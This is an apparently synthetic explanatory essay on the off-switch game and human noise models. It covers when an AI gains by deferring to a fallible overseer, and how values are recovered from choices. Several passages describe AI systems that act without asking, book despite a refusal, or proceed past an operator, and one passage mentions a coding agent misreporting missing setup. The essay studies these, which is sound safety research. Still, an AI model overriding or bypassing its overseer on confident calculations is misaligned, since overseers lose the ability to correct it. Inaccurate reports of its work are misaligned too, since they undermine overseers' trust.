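# Models of human noise, the recovery of values from choices, and an AI's reasons to defer

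## Noisy choices, recovered values and the decision to defer

When a person switches off an AI system that is working for them, the system may have been about to do something the person would have regretted. Or its plan may have been good, and the person misread it, was tired, or hit the wrong key. A system built to serve the person's values has to judge which of these happened, but it can't tell from the switch-off alone.

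The problem already arises in ordinary software work. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) discusses a recorded session in which a coding agent tried to read a script at the wrong path, even though an earlier search had located the file. The agent later reported that a piece of setup was missing when the source it had inspected contained it. If a supervisor had stopped the agent after the failed read, that might have been a sound judgement on its work, or an overreaction to a slip that it would have repaired a moment later. Other cases are much easier because the person's choice is almost no evidence about the machine's performance. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues imagine an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and remark that it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

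Most people fall somewhere between the supervisor and the toddler. To estimate where a particular person falls, an AI needs a model of how that person's choices depart from what they want. Economists and psychologists have built many such models, and AI researchers use them to estimate what a person values from their choices and to work out whether an AI should let the person override it.

### The basic terms

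*Utility* is a number that represents how good an outcome is for someone. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) defines it as a function that ranks outcomes exactly as the person's preferences do. If Ana likes tea better than coffee, tea might get 5 and coffee 3. Under that definition, 500 and 3 would do just as well, because only the order matters.

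A *menu* is the set of options from which someone chooses, such as tea, coffee and juice at breakfast. A *choice probability* is how often the person would take a given option if offered the same menu repeatedly, such as tea on 80 mornings out of 100. According to Cambridge University Press's description of the textbook *Stochastic Choice Theory*, people do reverse a substantial fraction of their choices between trials, whether the trials are days or only minutes apart.

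A *noise model* is an assumption about how utilities determine choice probabilities. In a crude one, Ana picks the drink she likes better nine times in ten, whatever the drinks are. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a logistic model, in which a person approves an action of utility U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where β is the *noise level*. Mistakes therefore become rarer as the stakes rise. The person almost never errs when β is near zero and chooses almost at random when it is very high.

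Given a noise model, choice probabilities *identify* a utility when unlimited data would leave only one value that fits them. If Ana takes tea every morning, an observer learns that she prefers it but not by how much, so the size of her preference is not identified. *Misspecification* is a difference between the noise model the AI assumes and the way the person really chooses. If Ana grabs the nearest cup, an observer who assumes she chooses carefully will credit her with tastes she doesn't have.

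*Reward inference* means estimating a utility or reward function from behaviour. Researchers call it inverse reinforcement learning when the behaviour is a sequence of actions. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) concede in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that reward inference algorithms are often misspecified in practice, because people rarely choose perfectly or make exactly the errors that the standard models describe.

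### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked when a machine would have reason to leave its off switch alone. The question reflects an old worry that a machine with a fixed objective has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, since it usually cannot achieve the objective while off. This holds even if nobody gave the machine an instinct for self-preservation.

The game has two players, an AI and an *overseer*, the human who can approve the AI's proposed action or switch the AI off. U is the action's utility to the overseer, and switching the AI off has utility zero. The overseer knows U but cannot simply write it down for the AI. The AI has only a probability distribution over U, and it tries to maximize the overseer's utility. It moves first, and can act without asking, propose the action and wait, or shut itself down. The overseer's decision counts only if the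 AI waits.

| The AI's move | Utility if the overseer would switch it off | Utility if the overseer would allow the action |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | U | U |
| Propose and wait | 0 | U |
| Shut itself down | 0 | 0 |

The AI gains from waiting only if the overseer's decision depends on U. If the switch went off at random, waiting would be worth some fraction of the action's expected utility, and that fraction can't exceed the larger of the full expected utility and zero. Russell makes a more general point in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, that a machine can replace its uncertainty about the objective with an average only if no further evidence about the objective will arrive. An overseer who responds to U supplies such evidence.

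The AI researcher Stuart Russell illustrated the game with a hotel booking, an example Neth (2025) retells in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob knows, her utility from the booking is equally likely to be any value between −40 and 60. Booking outright is therefore worth 10 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. Suppose Rob can also ask Alice first, and she makes no mistakes, so she approves the booking exactly when it is good for her. There is a 60% chance that she approves, in which case the hotel is worth 30 on average. Otherwise she refuses and gets 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average, which is more than the 10 from booking outright.

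The gap of 8 is the *override value*, written Δ: the expected utility of deferring minus that of the AI's best option without asking. The AI defers when Δ is positive. To see where the 8 comes from, split the prospects of the action into an expected gain G = E[max(U, 0)] and an expected harm L = E[max(−U, 0)]. For the hotel G is 18. L is 8, a 40% chance of a harm that averages 20. Acting without asking brings both, so it is worth G − L. A faultless overseer lets every good action through and stops every bad one, so deferring is worth G. Hence

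Δ = G − max(G − L, 0) = min(G, L).

A faultless overseer prevents the harm L if the AI would otherwise have acted, and secures the gain G if it would otherwise have shut down. Neither L nor G can be negative, so Δ can't be either. Δ is strictly positive whenever the AI assigns some probability both to U > 0 and to U < 0, even if it is almost sure its plan is good.

An AI that is almost sure whether U is positive or negative gains little by asking, though. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plotted Δ for an AI whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve, and found that it grows with the curve's spread and shrinks as the average moves away from zero in either direction. With a standard deviation of 10, the formula gives a Δ of about 4 when the average is 0, about 0.8 when it is 10, and less than 0.1 when it is 20. An AI that is certain of U gains nothing by asking.

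Neth points out that the guarantee assumes the AI maximises expected utility, is certain to update its beliefs by the rules of probability, and has perfect access to the overseer's preferences. The last assumption is the least plausible for real people, and without it Δ can be negative.

The noise model also determines how much Rob can infer from a refusal. If Alice never errs, her refusal proves that the hotel was bad for her. Suppose instead that she chooses wrongly one time in ten, whether the hotel is good or bad for her. If Rob started with a 40% probability that the hotel was bad, a refusal raises it to 86%. If she errs four times in ten, the same refusal raises it only to 50%. Rob has the same evidence and prior beliefs in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the noise model. If Rob assumes the lower error rate when the higher one is true, it will be far too confident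 that the hotel was bad.

Later work relaxes the original game's assumptions. *The Oversight Game* (2025) spreads the choice between acting and asking over many steps, and includes the original as the special case in which the human always checks and the game ends after one decision. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) keeps the human's private knowledge of what she wants and gives the AI private knowledge of how good its proposal is likely to be. The effect of the noise model is still easiest to see in the one-shot version.

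### Grades of recovery

An AI can learn someone's utilities to different degrees by watching them choose. Suppose Alice could have the expensive hotel, a guesthouse or no booking.

| What the AI recovers | What it then knows about Alice |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Any utilities fit what she did |
| The sign of U | She would rather have the hotel than no booking |
| The ranking of options | Hotel, then guesthouse, then no booking |
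| Utility differences up to an unknown scale | Going from nothing to the guesthouse matters twice as much to her as going from the guesthouse to the hotel |
| Utility differences on a known scale | Those steps are worth 20 and 10, in units the AI can compare with other things she cares about |

The bottom grade is a real possibility, because behaviour doesn't determine a person's values without an assumption about how wants lead to choices. Someone who books the guesthouse may like guesthouses, or may dislike them but consistently choose against their own preferences. The sign of U is itself a ranking of two options, the proposed action and being switched off.

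A full ranking of outcomes is not enough to choose well under risk. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives a simple case. A safe action yields 0, and a risky one yields either a loss of 10 or a win, with equal chances. The win ranks first, the safe outcome second and the loss last, whether the win is worth 5 or 50. But the gamble is worth −2.5 on average if the win is 5 and 20 if it is 50, so an AI that knew only the ranking could not tell whether to take it.

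Errors in a person's choices can reveal how strongly they prefer one option to another. Skalse and colleagues compare a person who always picks the better of two courses of events with one who makes logistic errors. Perfect choices reveal only the order of the person's preferences, but logistic errors are more frequent when two options are close in value, so their frequency also shows how close the options are. If Alice takes the hotel over the guesthouse 73 times in 100, the gap between them under the logistic model is one unit of β, the noise level. The scale of her preferences therefore stays unknown unless something else fixes β. Skalse and colleagues take the noise level as given, and they stress that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. Many other kinds of error would not reveal the size of a preference.

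### What the AI has to know in order to defer

Skalse and colleagues also argue that a utility function often need not be identified uniquely. If every function that fits the data leads to the same decision, the remaining ambiguity does no harm. A noise model should therefore be judged by whether it is enough to settle the decision at hand, and the decision to defer requires fairly little.

If the overseer never makes mistakes, the AI has a reason to defer as long as it thinks U could be either positive or negative. It doesn't have to work out which, because the overseer will allow the action if U is positive and stop it if U is negative.

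A fallible overseer sometimes gets the sign of U wrong, so the AI needs to know how often this happens and how much utility is lost when it does. Wängberg and colleagues reduce the problem to five numbers: the probability that U is positive, the average gain if it is, the average loss if it isn't, and the overseer's chance of judging correctly in each case. The first three matter only through G and L. Doubling every utility doubles the value of each of the AI's moves, so the choice between them depends only on the ratio of G to L and the two error rates, and the AI doesn't need to know the scale of the utilities.

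Machine learning has a closely related rule called learning to defer, in which a classifier hands some of its cases to a person. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) explains that when all mistakes are equally bad, the classifier should hand over a case if the person is more likely to be right than the classifier's best guess. A person can beat even an ideal predictor by having information the predictor lacks, which in the off-switch game is U.

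Wängberg and colleagues' calculation multiplies the overseer's chance of being right by the average stake. This is correct only if, among good actions and among bad ones, errors are no more common at small stakes than at large ones, so their five numbers are not always sufficient, although they present them as sufficient for any pattern of human error. Suppose Alice wrongly turns down one good hotel in ten. She loses much more if she would have loved those hotels than if she would barely have enjoyed them, though the error rate is the same. Under logistic noise, most errors occur at small stakes, so an AI that assumes such noise has to weight each possible error by how much utility would be lost. This requires the relative sizes of utilities as well as their signs.

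The known scale becomes necessary when asking has a downside. If Rob has to call Alice out of a meeting to ask about the hotel, it must weigh the interruption against an override value of 8, which requires measuring both in the same units.

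## What an AI gains by letting a fallible human override it

A real overseer can go wrong in two ways: by switching off an action that would have been good, or by approving one that turns out badly. Let e1 be the share of good actions that the overseer rejects, and e2 the share of bad actions that the overseer approves. Deferring to a faultless overseer is worth the whole expected gain G. A fallible one throws away the fraction e1 of that gain and lets through the fraction e2 of the expected harm L, so deferring is worth

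(1 − e1)G − e2·L.

Without asking, the AI can still get G − L by acting or 0 by shutting itself down. Subtracting the better of these gives

Δ = min[(1 − e2)L − e1·G, (1 − e1)G − e2·L].

When G is larger than L, the AI would otherwise act, and the first expression is the smaller. The overseer then prevents (1 − e2)L of harm but loses e1·G of good by mistakenly refusing good actions. When L is larger, the AI would otherwise shut down, and the second expression applies. Asking then allows some good actions to go ahead, along with some bad ones that the overseer mistakenly approves.

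If both error rates are zero, Δ equals min(G, L), as in the original game. With errors, Δ can be negative. If e1 + e2 = 1, the overseer approves good and bad actions equally often, which is no better than a random switch. If the two rates add up to less than 1, the answers carry some information about U, but whether it is enough depends on how unequal G and L are. In the hotel example, G was 18 and L was 8. If Alice errs at the same rate e in both directions, Δ = 8 − 26e, so Rob should ask her unless she is wrong more than about 31% of the time.

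If errors vary with the stakes, the formula still holds as long as e1 is the share of G lost to mistaken refusals and e2 is the share of L that mistaken approvals let through.

### A confident AI and a nearly perfect overseer

Thirty-one per cent is a generous allowance, and it shrinks fast as the AI becomes surer of its plan. Neth changes the hotel example so that Rob is 90% confident: Alice's utility from the booking is now equally likely to be anything between −10 and 90. G rises to 40.5 and L falls to 0.5. Booking outright is worth 40, and asking a faultless Alice is worth 40.5. If Alice's answer is wrong with probability ε whether or not the hotel is good for her,

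Δ = 0.5 − 41ε,

which reaches zero at ε = 0.5/41, or about 1.2%. An Alice who is right 98 times in 100 is already too unreliable for Rob to ask.

Nearly all of the damage comes from mistaken refusals. Suppose Alice never refuses a good hotel but approves half of the bad ones. Rob still gains 0.25 by asking her. If she refuses every bad hotel but also one in fifty good ones, he loses 0.31 by asking. When an AI is already inclined to act, the overseer can only change what it does by stopping it, so how often she stops it wrongly matters most.

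Neth answers the objection that an error rate above 1% is too pessimistic by arguing that the same example works for any error rate above zero if Rob is confident enough. With utilities between −1 and 99, for instance, the threshold falls to about one error in 10,000. Answers can also mislead in many ways. Rob may mishear a "no" as a "yes", which better microphones might fix, but Alice may also be lying, deceiving herself, or answering strategically, and engineers can't do much about that.

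### Hearing an answer and being bound by it

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected utility of someone who maximises expected utility and is certain to update correctly. Rob meets those conditions in Neth's example, so it seems odd that asking for Alice's opinion makes Rob worse off.

By Good's theorem, learning Alice's answer can't lower Rob's expected payoff as long as Rob remains free to ignore it. But Neth points out that when Rob defers, it also gives up the option of booking after she refuses, and the theorem doesn't cover that loss. At ε = 0.02, a refusal makes it about 84% likely that the hotel is bad for Alice, yet booking it anyway is still worth 2.8 on average, because a good hotel would be very good and a bad one only slightly bad. Rob's expected payoff is therefore 40 if it can hear her answer and then choose, in which case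 it books whatever she says, and 39.7 if her answer is binding.

The two-rate formula shows that if the AI would otherwise act, Δ is positive exactly when a refusal would persuade it not to. So an AI of this kind never gains by being bound, and it accepts a binding answer only when it would have followed the answer voluntarily.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, makes a similar distinction between deferral, in which the agent hands the decision to someone else, and clarification, in which it seeks information but keeps control. An agent that only ever asks for clarification may look deferential in use while leaving its user no power to stop it.

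Rob may be right to book if Alice's refusal is probably harmless noise and the likely benefit to her is large. Neth grants this when Rob's initial beliefs are sensible, but the off-switch game was attractive because designers did not have to get those beliefs right. A faultless Alice would correct Rob whatever it believed, provided it was not completely certain. Once her answers can mislead, Rob's prior beliefs determine whether it asks at all. If Rob is badly wrong and the hotel would in fact leave Alice 50 worse off, it books without asking, even though a 98%-reliable veto would almost certainly have prevented the loss. Neth adds a higher-stakes example from Russell, a climate intervention that permanently turns the sky orange. An AI confident that people will not mind could go ahead by the same calculation.

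An AI also might not want to listen. Some decision theories give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and an agent that follows one may refuse free evidence because it fears being misled. An agent that assigns some probability to its own failure to update correctly may refuse it too. Neth expects advanced systems to have this doubt about themselves, since exact updating is computationally intractable and any physical mechanism can fail.

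### Treating an erring human as two people

Wängberg and colleagues derive the two-rate formula differently. Game theory normally assumes that every player chooses rationally, which rules out a human who hits the wrong button, so they replace the erring human with a rational player whose utility function is u with probability p and −u otherwise. This works because the human has only two options, so a mistake always means choosing the worse one, as someone maximising −u would.

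Chance first decides whether U is positive or negative, and then whether the human maximises u or −u. The AI sees neither outcome, so it could be in any of four games. In two of them the AI and the human want the same thing, and in the other two they are opponents. The proof averages over the four games to express the value of deferring in terms of five numbers. Three of these determine G and L, and the other two determine e1 and e2, so that value is (1 − e1)G − e2·L.

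The last term of the printed theorem mistakenly uses the probability of a correct choice instead of the probability of a mistake. As printed, the theorem implies that deferring to a faultless overseer would be worth G − L, no better than acting, which can't be right. A corollary on when acting is better than asking also contains an error, because its printed condition could never hold. The correct condition is e1·G > (1 − e2)L.

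Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, call the utility-minimising human a counterintuitive assumption. It is plainly counterintuitive as psychology, but it does no mathematical harm with two options, because the mixture can reproduce any pair of error rates. It fails with three options. Suppose Alice likes the hotel best, then the guesthouse, then no booking. A moment's carelessness might easily lead her to book the guesthouse, whereas someone maximising −u would always choose no booking.

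### When errors depend on the stakes

The five numbers don't include how errors vary with the size of U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues include this in their logistic model with noise level β. We write π(U) for the probability that the overseer approves an action of utility U.

Suppose the AI's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Their Theorem 2 then says that

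Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(correction).

Here π′ is the slope of π, or how much the probability of approval rises for a small increase in U. A correction is any decision by the overseer that goes against what the AI would have done alone. This means switching the AI off if μ is positive and letting the action proceed if μ is negative.

The second term is what the AI would lose if corrections came as often as the overseer makes them, but at random. Each random correction would lose the AI |μ| on average, the expected advantage of its preferred option over the alternative. The first term is what the AI gains because the overseer's corrections respond to U. It is the AI's uncertainty, σ², multiplied by the overseer's average responsiveness to U. This gain is zero if the overseer is unresponsive, however uncertain the AI is, or if the AI is already certain, however responsive the overseer is.

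The theorem follows in a few lines. Deferring is worth E[U·π(U)], because the overseer either allows the action, which yields U, or stops it, which yields nothing. For a normal distribution, a standard identity known as Stein's lemma turns this into

E[U·π(U)] = μE[π] + σ²E[π′].

The theorem follows from subtracting the value of the AI's best alternative from the value of deferring. If μ is positive, the best alternative is to act, which is worth μ. The difference is then σ²E[π′] − μ(1 − E[π]), where 1 − E[π] is the probability that the overseer switches the AI off. If μ is negative, the best alternative is worth 0, so the difference is σ²E[π′] + μE[π], where μE[π] is −|μ| times the probability that the overseer lets the action go ahead.

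For any beliefs about U, E[U·π(U)] equals μE[π] plus the covariance between U and the probability of approval, a measure of how much the two move together. The normal distribution is needed only to rewrite that covariance as σ²E[π′] using Stein's lemma. In the original hotel example, with a faultless Alice, the covariance is 12 and the random-correction loss is 10 × 0.4 = 4, so the gain from deferring is 8, as before.

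Under logistic noise, the average slope is E[π(1 − π)]/β. The product π(1 − π) is at most ¼, which it reaches when the overseer is equally likely to approve or refuse, so the first term of the theorem is at most σ²/(4β). If μ = 1, σ = 2 and β = 4, the first term is at most 0.25 while the loss from corrections is at least 0.31, so the AI can't gain by deferring. As β approaches zero, the average slope approaches the probability density of U at zero, so an overseer who makes few errors is most useful when the action may well be near the border between good and bad.

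The AI can tolerate any amount of logistic noise in one case, when μ = 0. Acting and shutting down are then equally attractive to it, so random corrections don't lower its expected payoff, and any responsiveness the overseer has raises it.

### An AI that is certain

The opposite case is an AI with no uncertainty at all, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat in their Corollary 1. Such an AI believes that U has one particular value. If that value is positive, the only thing the overseer can add is a mistaken refusal, so

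Δ = −U(1 − π).

If U is negative, the overseer can change the outcome only by mistakenly approving the action, and Δ = U·π, which is again zero or less. Deferring is never better than the alternative, and is equally good only if the overseer is certain to choose correctly. The toddler in the self-driving car is close to this case, because the car is almost certain that it should drive safely to preschool and the passenger has poor judgment.

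The printed corollary assigns these two expressions to the wrong signs of U. This error would make Δ zero or positive for every overseer, however erratic, which contradicts the corollary's conclusion. The proof sketch for Theorem 2 makes the same error, but the theorem is correct.

Since Δ grows with σ, a designer could try to ensure that the AI always has a reason to ask by making it more uncertain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a version of the game where the AI receives a noisy estimate of a customer's preferences. The AI's incentive to wait rose with its uncertainty, but the utility it produced for the customer was highest when its uncertainty matched the evidence and fell beyond that point. The loss was steeper when the AI had more actions to choose from, because an AI that knows too little about what people want is also bad at choosing what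 to propose.

### How much noise is too much

Gaussian noise allows an exact calculation. Suppose the overseer perceives U plus an error drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation τ, and approves if the total is positive. Write Φ for the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution and φ for its density. Deferring is then worth

μΦ(μ/s) + (σ²/s)φ(μ/s), where s² = σ² + τ².

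This is a special case of a lemma that Benavoli and colleagues prove for a choice between a new option and the status quo. They give each option its own error, so τ² is twice the variance of each error. The formula also matches Theorem 2 term by term, with Φ(μ/s) as the overseer's overall probability of approving and φ(μ/s)/s as the average slope.

The table gives the results for μ = 1 and σ = 2, which describe an AI that mildly favours acting but puts the chance that the action is bad at about 31%. The second column shows what each noise level means for an action that would clearly benefit the overseer.

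| Noise level τ | Chance of refusing an action with U = 2 | Gain from responsiveness, σ²E[π′] | Loss from corrections, \|μ\|Pr(correction) | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 2% | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 16% | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 25% | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 31% | 0.35 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

Δ reaches zero at a τ of about 3.3. Most of the decline in Δ comes from the third column. More noise makes corrections somewhat more frequent, but it mainly weakens their connection with U. If the noise grew without limit, corrections would happen half the time regardless of U, and Δ would approach −0.5.

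This overseer can be quite unreliable and still be worth deferring to. At τ = 3 it rejects one clearly good action in four, and deferring roughly breaks even. Neth's Rob, by contrast, could tolerate barely one error in eighty. The two cases differ partly because Gaussian errors, like logistic ones, happen mostly when little is at stake, but mostly because this AI is far less sure of its plan. If the AI's σ were 4 instead of 2, deferring would gain it 0.68 even at τ = 4.

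All of this assumes that the AI's estimate of τ is correct. A wrong estimate also changes Δ, sometimes enough to change its sign.

### An AI that learns from choices

So far the AI's beliefs about U have had no specified source. Benavoli and colleagues have the AI learn them from the human's choices, and they model the exchange as a signalling game, in which one player has private information and sends a message that the other must interpret. The human's private information is a utility function and the noise in their choices, and the message is a set of pairwise comparisons. In the running example, the human compares amounts of butter for a risotto and might prefer 6.5 to 3.5. The AI uses these comparisons to update a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. It then considers a new recipe and can adopt it, keep the old one, or let the human decide.

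Their Proposition 4.1 covers four cases.

| | The human never errs | The human sometimes errs |
|---|---|---|
| The AI has no uncertainty about utility | Deferring ties with the best alternative | Deferring is never the best choice |
| The AI is uncertain about utility | Deferring is always a best choice | Deferring is best if Δ is at least zero |

The top row restates Corollary 1 in a setting where the AI has to learn. Here the result applies even if the AI doesn't know the human's utilities, as long as it calculates as though it did. A system that fits a single best utility function to the data and discards the rest of the distribution therefore belongs in the top row, even if its estimate is poor.

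Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations. In each, they drew a utility function at random, generated 30 noisy comparisons from it, and let four versions of the AI decide what to do. One version kept only a point estimate of the utility function. The other three represented uncertainty, two with Gaussian approximations of differing quality and one by sampling from the full distribution. The point-estimate AI never deferred. The other three deferred in some simulations, and their decisions differed little.

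The proposition guarantees the zero for any human who errs. The main finding is that the other three are close, which suggests that a crude representation of uncertainty preserves most of the reason to defer, at least in a problem this small. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers should avoid models, such as neural networks, that provide no measure of uncertainty. Strictly speaking, the result is evidence only against point predictions, whatever kind of model makes them. A neural network with a usable estimate of its own uncertainty would belong in the bottom row.

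The paper also considers a human who never chooses at random but can't tell two options apart when their utilities differ by less than some threshold. In that case, the human returns both. Deferring is then a mistake for a fully certain AI only when the difference is below the threshold, since the human chooses correctly when it is larger.

People who label data for AI companies often cannot select both options. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), a sequel, examines what happens when someone must choose between options they cannot compare. The person may pick one today and the other next week, which looks like error to the AI. An AI that treats such reversals as mistakes will overestimate e1 and e2 in the two-rate formula, and will see less reason to defer to that person on questions where their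 judgement is good.

### When asking has a cost, or the AI knows more

If asking a question takes time or attention worth c, the AI should defer only when Δ exceeds c. Even a small c breaks the tie in the top left corner of the table above. Benavoli and colleagues show that with any positive c, an AI without uncertainty never defers, even to someone who never errs. They recommend that people who value the off switch avoid making it hard for the AI to consult them.

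In machine learning, the standard objective for learning to defer adds the human's expected error to the cost of the query. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* stresses that the best rule under this objective does not simply hand over the cases in which the model is least certain. For example, two actions in the Gaussian formula might both have μ = 1. The AI is more uncertain about the first (σ = 2) than the second (σ = 1), but the overseer judges the first very noisily (τ = 4) and the second without error. Δ is −0.06 for the first and 0.08 for the second, so the AI should ask about the second, even though it is more certain of that action.

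In the off-switch game the overseer knows U, but a real supervisor may lack facts that the AI has, and so make mistakes even without noise. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* gives the example of a warehouse robot whose sensors detect that a shelf bracket is about to give way. Fetching an item from that shelf would be worth −840 to the operator. She can't see the bracket, and puts the chance of such a hazard at 30%. If the shelf is sound, the retrieval is worth 430 to her, so she estimates its value at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would approve it if asked. In this game the robot can only proceed or ask, and asking reduces the payoff by 100. Because the robot expects her to approve, it avoids that loss by proceeding without asking, and the shelf collapses.

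The operator has reasoned correctly from what she knows, yet in this situation her e2 is 1. Removing noise from her choices would not help. She and the robot would do better with an understanding that it asks only when it has detected a hazard. Its question would then be evidence of a hazard, and she would stop it. By the paper's calculation, this understanding improves on always proceeding by an average of 96, even after the cost of asking.

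Garber et al. (2025), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, study a version of the game in which the human and the AI may each have information the other lacks. Letting them communicate more never lowers their shared expected payoff, but an AI that plays optimally can defer less often with a limited channel than with no communication at all.

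## Random utility: what choice frequencies reveal

The calculations so far took the overseer's error rates as known. Rob, the booking assistant, would have to work them out from Alice's choices, and at first it can see only how often she picks each option. She might take the expensive hotel on six trips out of ten and turn it down on the other four. The refusals could be mistakes, or she could have wanted something else on those trips.

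The *random utility model* allows for both. On each occasion the person has a complete ranking of the options, without ties, and picks the highest-ranked option on the menu. The ranking varies between occasions, or between people, according to a fixed probability distribution. The chance that Alice picks the hotel from a menu is the total probability of the rankings that put the hotel above everything else on that menu. The model's only real restriction is that the distribution is the same for every menu.

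The idea goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who in 1927 described a judgement between two things as a comparison of two impressions that fluctuate from moment to moment. H. D. Block and Jacob Marschak introduced random utility models to economics in 1960. According to *Adjacencies on random ordering polytopes and flow polytopes* (2022), they showed that random utilities and random rankings are equivalent in many cases. If each option's utility is a fixed amount plus a random error, sorting the options by utility gives a ranking, and the distribution of the errors determines how likely each ranking is. Overseers with logistic or Gaussian noise are therefore special cases of random ranking models.

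### A test on three options

Suppose Rob has watched Alice choose many times from every possible menu.

| Menu | Hotel | Guesthouse | No booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Hotel or guesthouse | 60% | 40% | – |
| Hotel or no booking | 70% | – | 30% |
| Guesthouse or no booking | – | 65% | 35% |

When "no booking" is removed from the full menu, the hotel's share rises from 50% to 60%. Under the model, the extra 10 percentage points can come only from occasions when Alice ranks no booking first, the hotel second and the guesthouse last, so this ranking has a probability of 10%. The same kind of subtraction gives the probabilities of the other five rankings.

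| Ranking, best first | Probability |
|---|---|
| Hotel, guesthouse, no booking | 35% |
| Hotel, no booking, guesthouse | 15% |
| Guesthouse, hotel, no booking | 20% |
| Guesthouse, no booking, hotel | 10% |
| No booking, hotel, guesthouse | 10% |
| No booking, guesthouse, hotel | 10% |

Suppose Alice had chosen the hotel only 45% of the time when the guesthouse was the sole alternative, but still 50% of the time from the full menu. The subtraction would give one ranking a probability of −5%, so no distribution over rankings could produce her choices. With three options, such a distribution exists if and only if adding an option to a menu never raises another option's share.

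Larger sets need a longer calculation. Write P(x | A) for the probability of choosing x from menu A. The *Block–Marschak polynomial* for x and A is

q(x, A) = Σ (−1)^(number of options in B but not in A) × P(x | B),

where the sum runs over every menu B that contains all of A. With four options a, b, c and d, for example,

q(a, {a, b}) = P(a | ab) − P(a | abc) − P(a | abd) + P(a | abcd).

If the model holds, this is the probability that a beats b but loses to both c and d. In general, q(x, A) is the probability that x is the best option in A and worse than everything outside it. Block and Marschak saw that under the model none of these quantities can be negative, because they are probabilities. In 1978 Jean-Claude Falmagne proved the converse, that if none of them is negative, some distribution over rankings fits the choices exactly. *Frame-dependent Random Utility* (2025) also uses this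 result.

Falmagne's test needs choice frequencies from every menu, and ten options make 1,013 menus of two or more. In 1990, Daniel McFadden and Marcel Richter published a test that works with incomplete data, but *Random Utility with Unobservable Alternatives* (2023) points out that this test generally involves infinitely many inequalities.

Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues (2018), in *Does Random Consideration Explain Behavior when Choice is Hard?*, collected enough data to test the model on real people: 12,297 choices by 2,135 participants, covering every menu. Participants had to do a small mental task, set at three levels of difficulty, to understand the options. With all three levels pooled, the researchers rejected random utility. When they tested each level separately, they rejected it only at the middle one, where adding an option sometimes raised another option's share of choices.

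The model fit both the easy and the hard choices, but Aguiar and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that the same distribution of rankings lay behind both. There was no reason for the participants' preferences to change with the difficulty of the task. Aguiar and colleagues' explanation is that people overlook some options when choosing is hard. An AI that relied on the model's good fit at either level could therefore have recovered the wrong preferences.

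### Different tastes behind the same choices

Choice frequencies uniquely determine the distribution over rankings when there are three options, but may not when there are four, as Peter Fishburn showed in 1998 with a small example. Suppose a and b are hotels and c and d are guesthouses, with a and c by the sea and b and d in the centre of town. We write abcd for the ranking that puts a first and d last.

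In one population, half the people rank the options abcd and half rank them badc. Everyone prefers hotels to guesthouses, but half prefer the sea for either kind of lodging and half prefer the centre. In a second population, half rank the options abdc and half rank them bacd. Everyone still prefers hotels, but those who prefer the hotel by the sea prefer the guesthouse in the centre, and those who prefer the hotel in the centre prefer the guesthouse by the sea.

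The two populations have the same choice frequencies on every menu. If both hotels are on offer, each gets half the choices. If only one hotel is on offer, everyone takes it. If the menu has only the two guesthouses, each gets half. The populations have no ranking in common, so the choices don't even show which rankings people hold.

The frequencies don't show how one preference is related to another. Suppose Alice has picked hotel a over hotel b, and both turn out to be full. Rob should book guesthouse c if she comes from the first population and guesthouse d if she comes from the second. To find out which, he would need to see two choices that someone made under the same ranking. A survey that asks each person one question can't provide such a pair, however many people it reaches.

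*Identification in the Random Utility Model* (Turansick, 2021) proves that the distribution is unique unless it gives positive probability to two rankings that have the same group of options at the top, order that group differently, and also order the remaining options differently. The rankings abcd and badc are an example, with a and b as the top group. Exchanging their lower halves produces abdc and bacd. The exchange doesn't change the choice frequencies from any menu, because a choice from a menu with any top-group option depends only on the order within that group, and a choice from any other menu depends only on the order of the remaining options.

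Each group needs at least two members to have two possible orders, so the problem requires at least four options. An analyst with a larger set can check for it four options at a time. Whether it arises depends only on which rankings have positive probability.

This makes uniqueness rare in practice. Any model that gives every ranking some probability, as logistic noise does, violates Turansick's condition when there are four or more options. An analyst who assumes logistic noise still gets a single answer, but part of that answer comes from the assumption. According to Turansick's *The limits of identification in discrete choice* (2025), the fraction of all rankings that an identified model can include rapidly approaches zero as the number of options grows.

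Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proved in 2006 that choice frequencies do determine the distribution of rankings if the options are lotteries and every ranking obeys expected utility theory. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) finds that this is not true for non-expected utility in general, but remains true for disappointment aversion, in which people give extra weight to outcomes that fall short of what they expected.

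A different approach starts from a known order of the options and assumes that people differ only in how far they lean towards one end of it. Turansick applies this to Fishburn's example. Assuming the order a, b, c, d leaves only the first population possible, and assuming a, b, d, c leaves only the second. Both populations fit the data perfectly, so we can't tell from the data which order to assume.

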